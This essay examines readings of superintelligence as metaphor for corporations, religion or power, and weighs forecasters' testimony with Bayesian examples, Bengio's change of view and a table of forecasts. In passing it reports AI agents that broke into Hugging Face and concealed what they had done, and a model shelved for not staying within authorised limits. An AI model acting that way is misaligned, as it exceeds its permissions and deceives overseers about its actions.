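Some writers think stories about superintelligent machines are really about something that already has power over people and doesn't care about them. For the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, the runaway machine represents the corporation. Others think the predictions express religious or political ideas. If the machine stands for something else, it hardly matters whether it will be a thousand or a million times smarter than people.

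### How a metaphor works

The best-known modern account of metaphor is Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, its central claim is that people understand abstract things, such as time and emotions, by using what they know about more concrete ones, such as space and journeys.

One of their examples is the metaphor that love is a journey. In Lakoff's explanation, which appears in *Metaphor and Psychoanalysis*, the metaphor is a mapping in the mathematical sense. It pairs the parts of one subject, the source, with the parts of another, the target. The lovers correspond to the travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, and their common goals to the destinations.

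The mapping lets people use what they know about cars to draw conclusions about relationships. Travellers whose car is stuck can repair it or get out and walk, so a couple whose relationship is "stuck" seem to have the same choice between repairing it and leaving. Other facts about cars, such as their fuel economy, have no counterpart in relationships.

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source, and superintelligence can be either. When Chiang reads the runaway machine as a corporation, the machine is the source and the corporation is the target, so we learn something about corporations. When Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to ants, the ants are the source and the machine is the target. He is using a metaphor to describe a machine that he thinks people may literally build.

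Even the word "superintelligence" contains a metaphor, since *super* is Latin for "above". Lakoff and Johnson (1980) write in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* that up and down are among the few concepts people grasp directly from experience, and we use them to talk about many things that have no height.

Kevin Kelly thinks the metaphor of a ladder of intelligence is misleading. In The Technium, he compares it to the old idea of a ladder of life, with fish on a low rung and humans at the top. He prefers to picture evolution as a disc, with the first organisms at the centre and all living species around the rim, because cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have. He may be right about the ladder, but a sentence that contains a metaphor can still be literally true or false. "Prices rose last year" also describes something without height as if it had one,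 yet a statistician can check whether it is true.

### The machine as a corporation

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this plausible because they already know organisations that behave this way. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he writes, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

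His reading pairs the two subjects in some detail:

| In the story about the machine | In Chiang's reading |
|---|---|
| An AI that must pick as many strawberries as possible | A technology company that must grow as fast as possible |
| Strawberry fields over the whole Earth | A monopoly |
| The end of civilisation as a side effect | The harm a company does while it "disrupts" an industry |
| A machine that nobody can switch off | An internet industry that governments hardly regulate |
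| The search for a "friendly" AI | The neglected task of making companies serve the public |

The comparison centres on a lack of what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never ask whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations don't ask such questions either. The people who run them could, but the market doesn't reward them for it.

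This is a good description of some companies. Chiang also uses it against the forecast, since he thinks a really intelligent machine would have insight and stop. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), with a corporate example of his own. Facebook's employees know that users enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. In the same way, a machine could understand what people value without acting on it. If a corporation full of intelligent people can still behave like the strawberry picker, the comparison makes the strawberry picker more believable.

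*My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* uses corporations in this second way, to argue that the danger is literal. It argues that unplugging a dangerous AI, as people often suggest, might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange, because by the time an AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

#### Stross's slow AIs

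Like Chiang, Stross (2018) uses AI to explain corporations, but he also uses corporations to make predictions about AI. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, he calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began letting anyone register a company as a separate legal person for a fee.

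Corporations are artificial, they pursue goals, and they replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. Stross also finds instrumental convergence in them. A company needs revenue to survive whether it sells beer or life insurance, so companies with different purposes all pursue money. He describes Musk's car company, Tesla, as a "battery maximizer", and finds it funny that Musk worries about machines that maximise paperclips.

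Stross then argues that regulation has only partly controlled these slow AIs. Cars are much safer than they were in the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard, although road accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. But companies can influence the officials who regulate them, and the law is slow. Europe began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies in 2011, when there were already ways to track people without them. Uber had been operating for eight years before a court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross reasons that if the law barely keeps up with companies, it will do worse against software that changes faster.

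He reached that literal prediction through a metaphor. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, which he did not expect. In 2017 he saw little evidence that self-directed AI would come "any time now", a judgement that looks less sound now that companies sell AI agents.

#### Is a corporation literally a superintelligence?

Some people say that organisations are literally superintelligent. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He meant collective systems that regulate themselves.

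Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Groups often don't meet that standard, even though a large company can do things that no individual can, such as build an airliner. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had strong young players to advise them. Adding people to a company lets it do more work, but on a problem that one person has to think through alone, the company is only about as good as its best employee.

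Corporations aren't superintelligences, so their history is some evidence about powerful organisations with narrow goals, but much less about minds that outthink everyone trying to control them. If corporations were superintelligences, we could take reassurance about the forecast from the centuries humanity has lived with them.

### The machine as a god

In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He thinks it lets committed atheists have the comforts of faith without having to believe that God already exists. They only have to believe that engineers will build something with the same properties.

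The parallels are easy to find:

- The machine knows everything and can do anything.
- It will be benevolent if people program it correctly, and otherwise it will be the Devil.
- The faithful may live forever, as copies of their minds in a computer.
- The dead may return. Cegłowski imagines a machine that uses his memories to simulate his father, who "will always be disappointed in me".
- There is little time left, and the cause needs money.

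Stross also finds Christianity in transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology. He calls it a "warmed-over Christian heresy" and says that its story of the future has several places where a miracle happens. He traces part of it to Nikolai Fyodorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker whose disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the rocket equation. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a similar dream in Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which technology frees the mind from the mortal body.

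Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, drew a conclusion about machines from the parallel. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", he said in an interview in 2024 that Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, quotes. Mensch added that he was a strong atheist and therefore didn't believe in AGI. The "therefore" doesn't work. Atheists reject a being that is supposed to have created the universe, and nothing follows about whether software can do a lawyer's job. (Mensch expected AI to change people's work within about two years, so he wasn't dismissing the technology.)

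The religious reading accounts for the interest in immortality, which has no obvious connection with intelligence, and for the tone of Gawdat's remark that "we were creating a God". It explains less well why some people expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, with no heaven afterwards.

A prediction can resemble religious prophecy and still come true. The atomic bomb worked, though the Book of Revelation also describes fire coming down from heaven and Robert Oppenheimer said the first explosion reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture. Cegłowski himself begins with the physicists who wondered whether that explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They dealt with this apocalyptic fear by calculating the energy of the reactions.

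Cegłowski would answer that nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence, so we have to rely partly on what he calls the outside view, which considers the people making a claim as well as their arguments. In his example, people in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Their arguments may be impossible to refute on the spot, but anyone with experience of cults will be right not to join. This is sensible advice for someone who can't judge the arguments. It is less useful when there is evidence to examine, and by 2026 people could examine what AI systems did.

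### The prophecy as a strategy for power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, is interested in what people achieve by talking about superintelligence more than in what it stands for. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he argued that the prophecy of superintelligence is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power".

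His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The companies that build AI warn that it could destroy humanity.
2. They present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, so the warning makes them look indispensable.
3. Future catastrophe takes up the attention that politicians and the public could give to present harms, such as software that times warehouse workers' every movement.
4. Because the companies say that superintelligence is inevitable, the question of whether anyone should build it never comes up.

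When technology leaders say that progress is inevitable and nobody can stop it, O'Sullivan thinks they mean that nobody can stop them. He also finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years convenient, because it is near enough to justify huge investments but too far away for anyone to have to answer for it yet.

O'Sullivan's main example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board, whose job was to put humanity's interests before profit, dismissed Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity was abandoned as soon as it conflicted with money. The episode shows who had power at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of what the employees believed, since someone who thought superintelligence was coming might also have wanted Altman in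 charge of it.

The third step assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. O'Sullivan mentions that the European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and the risks of future systems, so lawmakers can deal with both. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, shares the complaint that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks. But he still treats human-level AGI as a literal possibility, and explores the risk that it could concentrate the world economy in its owners' hands and break democratic institutions.

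O'Sullivan grants that the early theorists of superintelligence clarified real questions about control. He also says that his political proposals, such as public ownership of computing power, don't depend on whether a superintelligence arrives. He is right about that, so his essay is mostly compatible with the literal forecast. He comes closest to contradicting it when he writes that the prophecy fulfils itself by attracting money. But if investors fund a superintelligence because someone predicted one, and the engineers succeed, the prediction was right.

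### Libraries, markets and minds

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social and computer scientists, think the mind is a misleading metaphor for large AI models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss the models as intelligent agents that may one day become superintelligent. They see the models as a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated. They compare them to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies (quoted in Pixel Envy, *Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*).

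A market price illustrates the comparison. Thousands of buyers and sellers each know something about the supply of wheat, and the price combines what they know into one number that a baker can use without meeting any of them. A language model similarly combines the writing of millions of people into answers that a reader can use without finding the original texts. The wheat market seems to "know" a lot, but nobody thinks it is a person. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, describes the models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

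On this account, asking how many times smarter than a human a large model is makes as little sense as asking the same of a library. A library contains far more than anyone could know, but expanding it would not give it ambitions. *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 paper that continues this work, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The account fits question-answering chatbots better than the systems of 2026. Companies now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and connect them to tools that let them act. Unlike libraries, the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months after that paper divided up work and concealed what they had done.

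The comparison with bureaucracies works better because a bureaucracy acts. It collects taxes and sends people to prison, even though no single official may have chosen the outcome. A large model could be a social technology in this sense and still get out of control. In that case, describing what the system can do and who can stop it is more informative than calling it an "agent".

### Ants, emus and aliens

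People who expect a superintelligence also need comparisons, because nobody has observed one. An argument from a comparison works only if both cases share the features that produce the conclusion. Bostrom, for example, argues that our fate could depend on a superintelligence as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. Gorillas are in this position because we are more intelligent than they are, so his argument holds only if greater intelligence would give machines the same power over people.

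The comparison with ants illustrates a different feature, indifference. People rarely hate ants, but builders don't check for anthills before they lay a foundation, and a superintelligence might harm people in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because ants didn't create us, can't read our plans and can't negotiate with us. It is also less alarming than it sounds, since there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants and builders have never disturbed most of them.

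Cegłowski answers these comparisons with examples of animals that more intelligent humans couldn't control. Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, but he couldn't talk his cat into its carrier if it didn't want to go. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but it would have scratched him. In the 1930s the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were damaging farmers' crops, but the emus scattered and the army failed to defeat them.

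The cat example shows that intelligence is not the same as persuasion, and that a mind without hands is at a disadvantage. But most cats do end up at the vet, because people have invented carriers, treats and thick gloves. Australians also had more success against the emus later, when they used bounties and fences. In both cases, the animal seems to win only if we consider just the first attempt. A machine that failed once might also try another method, unless people had already switched it off.

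The alien is an even more flexible comparison, since it can stand for a colleague with unusual ideas or for a threat. Kelly recommends thinking of AIs as "artificial aliens" because their usefulness lies in thinking differently from us. People invented a kind of flight that no bird uses, with a propeller and fixed wings, and he expects them to invent new kinds of thinking too. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom the critic Nora Khan quotes, sees a threat, and asks how anyone could bargain with a machine that thinks in dimensions we can't conceive of. Both versions leave out the most important fact about present models, which is that they learned from human writing, and this makes the alien an awkward fit for them.

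#### Khan's case for symbolic language

In *Towards a Poetics Of Artificial Superintelligence* (2015, revised 2020), Khan argues that people can't think about a superintelligence without metaphors. Nobody has an intuitive sense of a thought ten million times faster than a signal between neurons, she says, so just stating the figure gives readers nothing to imagine. Most of the images people do have are too human. She quotes the poet Jackie Wang, who visited the UFO museum in Roswell and was disappointed to find that its aliens looked like people with bigger heads and fewer fingers.

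Khan therefore proposes a glossary of better images, including a swarm, a star system, a search party and a hurricane. The hurricane comes from Bostrom, who told the journalist Ross Andersen that it is best to think of an AI as a primordial force of nature, strong but indifferent. In Khan's version of this image, a superintelligence "can only be tracked and charted, never controlled". She thinks better metaphors could reduce the danger by preparing people for it.

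Khan is right that a number such as ten million gives readers little to picture, and she is right about the people with bigger heads. But comparing a superintelligence to a hurricane is misleading in other ways. A hurricane doesn't plan, so it won't look for a gap in a sea wall, whereas a superintelligence might. People would also have to build a superintelligence and could decide not to, but they have no such choice about hurricanes. Because hurricanes can't be controlled, the comparison may lead readers to believe that a superintelligence can't be either, although Khan has given no argument for that.

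Using several conflicting images partly solves this problem. Bostrom also compares humanity to a child holding a bomb, with no adults in the room. A bomb, a hurricane and a person standing over an anthill have almost nothing in common, so anyone who keeps all of them in mind is less likely to mistake one for a literal description of superintelligence.

#### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei summed up the system he imagined as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase sounds more literal than the hurricane, and parts of it are literal. Examining each feature separately shows where the phrase can support an argument.

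| Feature of a country of geniuses | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Millions of workers who can divide up a project | Yes, because one model can run as many copies |
| Experts in every field | Partly, because present models are much better at some kinds of work than others |
| People who disagree and catch each other's mistakes | Only in part, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes |
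| A population that takes decades to grow | No, because the owner can add copies as soon as there are chips to run them |
| Dependence on laboratories and slow experiments | Yes |
| Its own land, power stations and army | No, because the data centre stands in somebody else's country |
| Citizens who own what they produce | No, because the company owns it |
| A national interest | Unknown |

Amodei used the image to estimate how much faster biology could advance. It suits that purpose because his argument relies on the number of workers and their need for experiments, both of which carry over. An argument that the data centre would behave like a hostile foreign power would rely on the last row. Anyone who found the image reassuring because the world has coped with new countries before would be overlooking the fact that no country has ever doubled its population in a week.

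### The word as a label

A word can lose its original meaning without becoming a metaphor. People say "supermarket", for example, without comparing the store to an ordinary market. In 2025 and 2026, companies and governments began to use "superintelligence" in much the same way, as a name.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter entitled *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals and be better friends. They would probably use it through their glasses. This describes a very good assistant, and the name would suit an advertisement for it whether or not it outdid the best humans at everything. Zuckerberg may also have meant the word in that stronger sense, because he wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* stretches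 the word further, applying it to a hopeful vision of AI that strengthens democracy.

The American government went furthest in using the term as another name for AI. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press used "AI" instead in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, without losing any information. A few days earlier the American government had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese government called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

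On 4 October, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. Constantin reported that seventeen countries endorsed it, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria, Cyprus and the United Kingdom, and that the text never uses the words "artificial intelligence". It describes a future in which robotic laboratories run hundreds of experiments at once. Such laboratories would be useful, but they don't require a machine that surpasses every scientist. Endorsing the vision therefore doesn't mean that these seven European governments believe in a superintelligence of Bostrom's kind.

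Replacing "superintelligence" with "AI" is a quick way to tell how someone is using the word. If the meaning stays the same, as it does in the accord, the word is just a label for AI. Son's claim that superintelligence will arrive in two years no longer makes sense after the replacement, because AI arrived long ago. The new usage still makes claims like his harder to judge, because once a government calls every advanced model "super intelligence", a headline announcing that superintelligence is here can be true by that definition alone.

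### Does a metaphorical reading count against the forecast?

Kelly, Chiang and Newport all take talk of superintelligence literally and reject the forecast, which is easy to confuse with reading it as a metaphor. When Kelly calls superhuman AI a myth, he means that people believe in it without evidence. In *Ted Chiang*, Perrigo's interview for Time, Chiang calls a computer that makes itself smarter "a really interesting story idea" but finds it jarring when people expect it to happen. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* argues that nobody has any idea how to build such a machine.

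The forecasters also say that they mean it. Newport reports that the Anthropic employees whose warning he criticises believe uncontrollable systems might wipe out humanity. Chiang concluded that such fears were "probably genuine" and rejected the theory that technology companies spread them to distract the public. If that were the purpose, he wrote, Zuckerberg would have been issuing the loudest warnings in 2017, but he was complacent about AI.

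Chiang thinks Silicon Valley "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", so he doesn't claim that Musk was consciously talking about capitalism. Alexander's work as a psychiatrist has made him distrust such theories about why people believe things. In his example, a patient says that her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist decides that she must hate them herself and is projecting the feeling onto him. It later turns out that the husband is abusing the children.

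Alexander adds that almost any two things resemble each other in some way. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that isn't evidence that real black holes don't exist. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because the same process would drive both, and it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody can build one. He also points out that the theory began with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, before Silicon Valley took it up.

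Some commenters on his post thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. They are right about most of the essay. But Chiang also says that the fears needn't reflect a real threat, and the resemblance can't support that claim.

A theory about why people believe in superintelligence can still matter, because it changes how much their belief is worth as evidence. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this century, before finding out what AI researchers think. Suppose also that many researchers would expect it with a probability of 80% if it really were coming, and 20% if it weren't. On learning that many of them do expect it, the person should raise the estimate to

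(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Now suppose that Cegłowski is right and the wish for a god would make researchers expect a superintelligence even if none were coming, so that the second probability is also 80%. The estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 20%.

The religious explanation returns the person's estimate to where it started, but lowering it further would take evidence about machines. Cegłowski seems to have understood this, since he offers eleven arguments about intelligence and technology before he mentions religion. One is that AI systems have no part that anyone could repeatedly adjust to make them better at improving themselves. That was a reasonable claim in 2016, but it is much harder to make now that the systems write most of their developers' code.

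## Do the speakers mean it, and how much should their interests and record count?

Most people who make the boldest predictions about superintelligence would profit if others believed them. Their predictions may still be true, but they are weaker evidence than the same predictions from someone with nothing to gain.

### Who profits?

Masayoshi Son has the most obvious interest. According to Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an ‘Insult,’ Delays Retiring*, SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI by June 2026, when SoftBank itself was worth ¥38 trillion, or roughly $230 billion. SoftBank also owns about 90% of Arm, and Son expects demand for Arm's processors to grow as AI spreads. At that month's shareholders' meeting, he said calling such a young industry a bubble was an insult. If investors decided AI was a bubble, SoftBank's holdings would lose much of their value,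 so he had a reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

But the same stake suggests that he does believe in AI. Few people would commit more than a quarter of their company's market value to something they didn't believe in. He also presented the idea of a machine with an IQ of 10,000 to investors in November 2015, a month before OpenAI was announced. His investment in OpenAI therefore can't be the reason he started making such claims, although it may be a reason he still makes them.

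Son's financial plans are much more modest than his predictions. He told shareholders that SoftBank was on track to be worth ¥200 trillion by 2040. That is 5.3 times its value in June 2026, or growth of about 13% a year. This would be an excellent return, but it seems small for a company that expects to be a leading owner, from about 2028, of machines ten thousand times smarter than people. Competition might pass most of the gains on to customers, but the target still fits a belief in a long technology boom at least as well as a belief in superintelligence.

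Elon Musk had a financial interest too. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that Musk was trying to raise billions of dollars for his company xAI when he made that prediction.

Frightening predictions can also be good advertising. If a company warns that its next model might escape human control, customers may conclude that its current one is very capable. Xataka, a Spanish technology website, reported that some readers saw Alexandr Wang's November 2026 warning as just the story he has to sell as Meta's head of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the warning but pointed out that Wang hadn't offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in.

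The advertising theory doesn't easily explain why companies keep issuing warnings that their opponents can use against them. In March 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction of new AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites calls by technology leaders for a pause and for a prohibition on superintelligence. Companies that need data centres gain little from advertising that helps politicians ban new ones. But they may have misjudged the effect and expected the warnings to bring them customers and mild regulation.

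### How much should testimony move a listener?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and then hears Son say that it will. Suppose also that Son would say this with a probability of 95% if it were true, and 90% if it were false, because SoftBank needs optimistic investors in either case. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new estimate should be

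(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 10.5%.

Now suppose that a researcher at an AI company gives up valuable shares in order to warn the public that superintelligence is close. This is unlikely to happen in any case, but let's say the probability is 30% if the warning is true and 5% if it is false. The estimate then becomes

(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%.

These probabilities are invented, but the principle doesn't depend on them. A statement's weight as evidence depends on how much likelier it is to be made if it's true than if it's false. That ratio is only about 1.06 for Son's statement and six for the researcher's. A denial from Son would be more informative than his usual prediction, since on the same figures it would roughly halve the estimate, to 5%.

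The 5% has to cover researchers who are sincere but mistaken. If people at AI companies mostly talk to one another and share the same fears, mistaken warnings will be more common. Raising the 5% to 15% lowers the listener's new estimate from 40% to 18%. A second resignation by a friend of the first researcher would also be weaker evidence than the first, because the two probably based their opinions on the same conversations.

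A speaker with no commercial interest can still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is good evidence of sincerity. But in 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals were still hiring radiologists ten years later.

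Testimony is also limited by what the speaker could know. A researcher inside an AI company may know how quickly unreleased models are improving. But nobody has observed a machine a thousand times smarter than people, so even an honest insider can't testify to that number.

### Actions that cost something

OpenAI has delayed some of its own work. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

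Delays like these are expensive for a company with strong competitors, but they can also be good business. Customers don't want software that breaks into other people's computers, and after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to worry about politicians and regulators. A carmaker that postpones a model for a brake fault must believe the fault is real, but it may have no opinion about the cars of 2035. OpenAI's delays are good evidence that it takes the dangers of its present models seriously, but much weaker evidence that it expects a superintelligence.

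Offers to slow down if everyone else does are weaker evidence of sincerity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, includes several. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. Someone who was sincerely afraid might say this, since stopping alone could hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But someone who expected no agreement could say it just as easily, because he wouldn't expect to have to keep the promise.

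Individuals have taken larger risks. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. CBS News reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested and become fully his. Two weeks later, several people who still worked at AI companies endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their employers would lose a great deal if the bill passed, so they are unlikely to have expected their support to help their careers.

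These people probably mean what they say. But the leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and in a group that large a few will sincerely hold almost any opinion. A handful of resignations and endorsements would be much more informative if we knew what share of the companies' other employees privately agreed.

Some sceptics have no AI company to promote either. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and worries instead about the people who control the technology. Since disinterested people disagree this much, we can't settle the matter by finding out who is sincere.

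### Why Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio's case is unusually informative because he publicly rejected the claims and later revised part of his position at some personal sacrifice. In January 2022, the Montreal newspaper La Presse published an article that quoted Mo Gawdat and predicted that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. Bengio responded on his blog with a post titled *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*.

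He wrote that the best AI researchers couldn't seriously make such predictions, except as part of a science fiction film. Research can get stuck for decades, as it has in the search for a single theory of all physical forces, or speed up after a breakthrough, as it did with deep learning. He thought readers should be more suspicious of a forecast the more precise it was, and he compared people who name an exact date to Nostradamus. (He was a little unfair to Gawdat, whom he described as an office manager at Google.)

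But Bengio accepted that superintelligence is possible. He argued that brains are machines, so there is no reason to think people can't build something at least as intelligent. A machine could also have more memory, more data and fewer of the biases that humans inherited from evolution, so it could be smarter than people. He considered it far from certain that anyone could build one "wildly more intelligent", because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow and nobody knows the limits of intelligence.

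OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the La Presse article. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed, because it had mastered language well enough to essentially pass the Turing test, which he had not expected. He then saw that GPT-4 was visibly better at step-by-step reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in its design. He had worked for more than two years on a method to improve that kind of reasoning, so he could imagine how someone might close the rest of the gap.

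Bengio had previously thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By August 2023, he was 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he describes the same change as a move from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, but there he gives 95% confidence and refers to superhuman intelligence rather than human-level AI.

These two ranges overlap only at 20 years. If he was ever as confident in the first as he became in the second, he was badly wrong one of those times. That would be a reason to widen his range, but he narrowed it. His new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it's too early to tell whether it was right.

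Hinton also persuaded Bengio that machines wouldn't stop at the human level, because digital systems can copy what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Bengio notes that speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading aloud a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 13,000 years. This very large difference is literal, but it describes how fast machines share knowledge, not how intelligent they are.

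Bengio found the change emotionally hard. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about losing control of AI, and understood the argument without letting it affect how he felt about his own work. In 2023 he had to consider that the research he had built his career on might be dangerous. He also thought about his grandchild, who was 20 months old. In the FAQ he writes that he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry.

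Bengio spoke against his own interest when he gave up a flattering view of his life's work for a painful one, and he named the evidence that had changed his mind. He thinks he had been "looking the other way", which shows that even a sincere expert can be slow to accept a conclusion he doesn't like.

He seems never to have accepted the number. The billion doesn't appear in his account of why he changed his mind, and his argument about danger doesn't need it. In the FAQ, he calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He adds that it could be a major threat without being supremely intelligent, since even a virus, which has no intelligence, could destroy humanity.

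Instead of a multiplier, he gives readers four questions and asks them to supply the probabilities:

- A: within ten years, will we know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford?
- B: if so, will someone tell it to do something catastrophic?
- C: if so, will someone give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned?
- D: if B or C happens, will existing defences protect us?

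The risk is then roughly

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

A reader who answers 50% to every question gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. None of the questions is about how many times smarter than people the machine is.

Bengio later signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". He had changed his mind about the date and the danger, but he still did not say how many times smarter than humans AI would be.

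### Which forecasts came true?

Good's and Vinge's forecasts of superhuman machines both expired unfulfilled. Most of the more recent ones aren't due yet.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank: more than 30 billion transistors on a chip | 2015 | 2018 | Roughly right, perhaps a little early |
| Son: machines with an IQ of 10,000 | 2017 | About 2047 | Son has replaced it with earlier dates |
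| Son: ASI | June 2024 | About 2034 | Son has replaced it with an earlier date |
| Son: ASI | June 2026 | About 2028 | Open |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk: AI smarter than all humans | April 2024 | 2029 | Open |
| Altman: superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | September 2024 | March 2030 at the earliest | Open |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes a demanding Turing test | By 2002 | 2029 | Open |
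| LeCun: models trained on text alone will never learn certain simple facts about objects | January 2022 | None | Wrong by 2023 |
| Superforecasters: a 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad | 2022 | End of 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |

Musk's first forecast is the clearest failure. In March 2026, three months after his deadline, the best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people can solve. His second forecast was that AI would be smarter than every human on Earth within five years. Taken literally, that means smarter than any one human, so he presumably meant all humans together.

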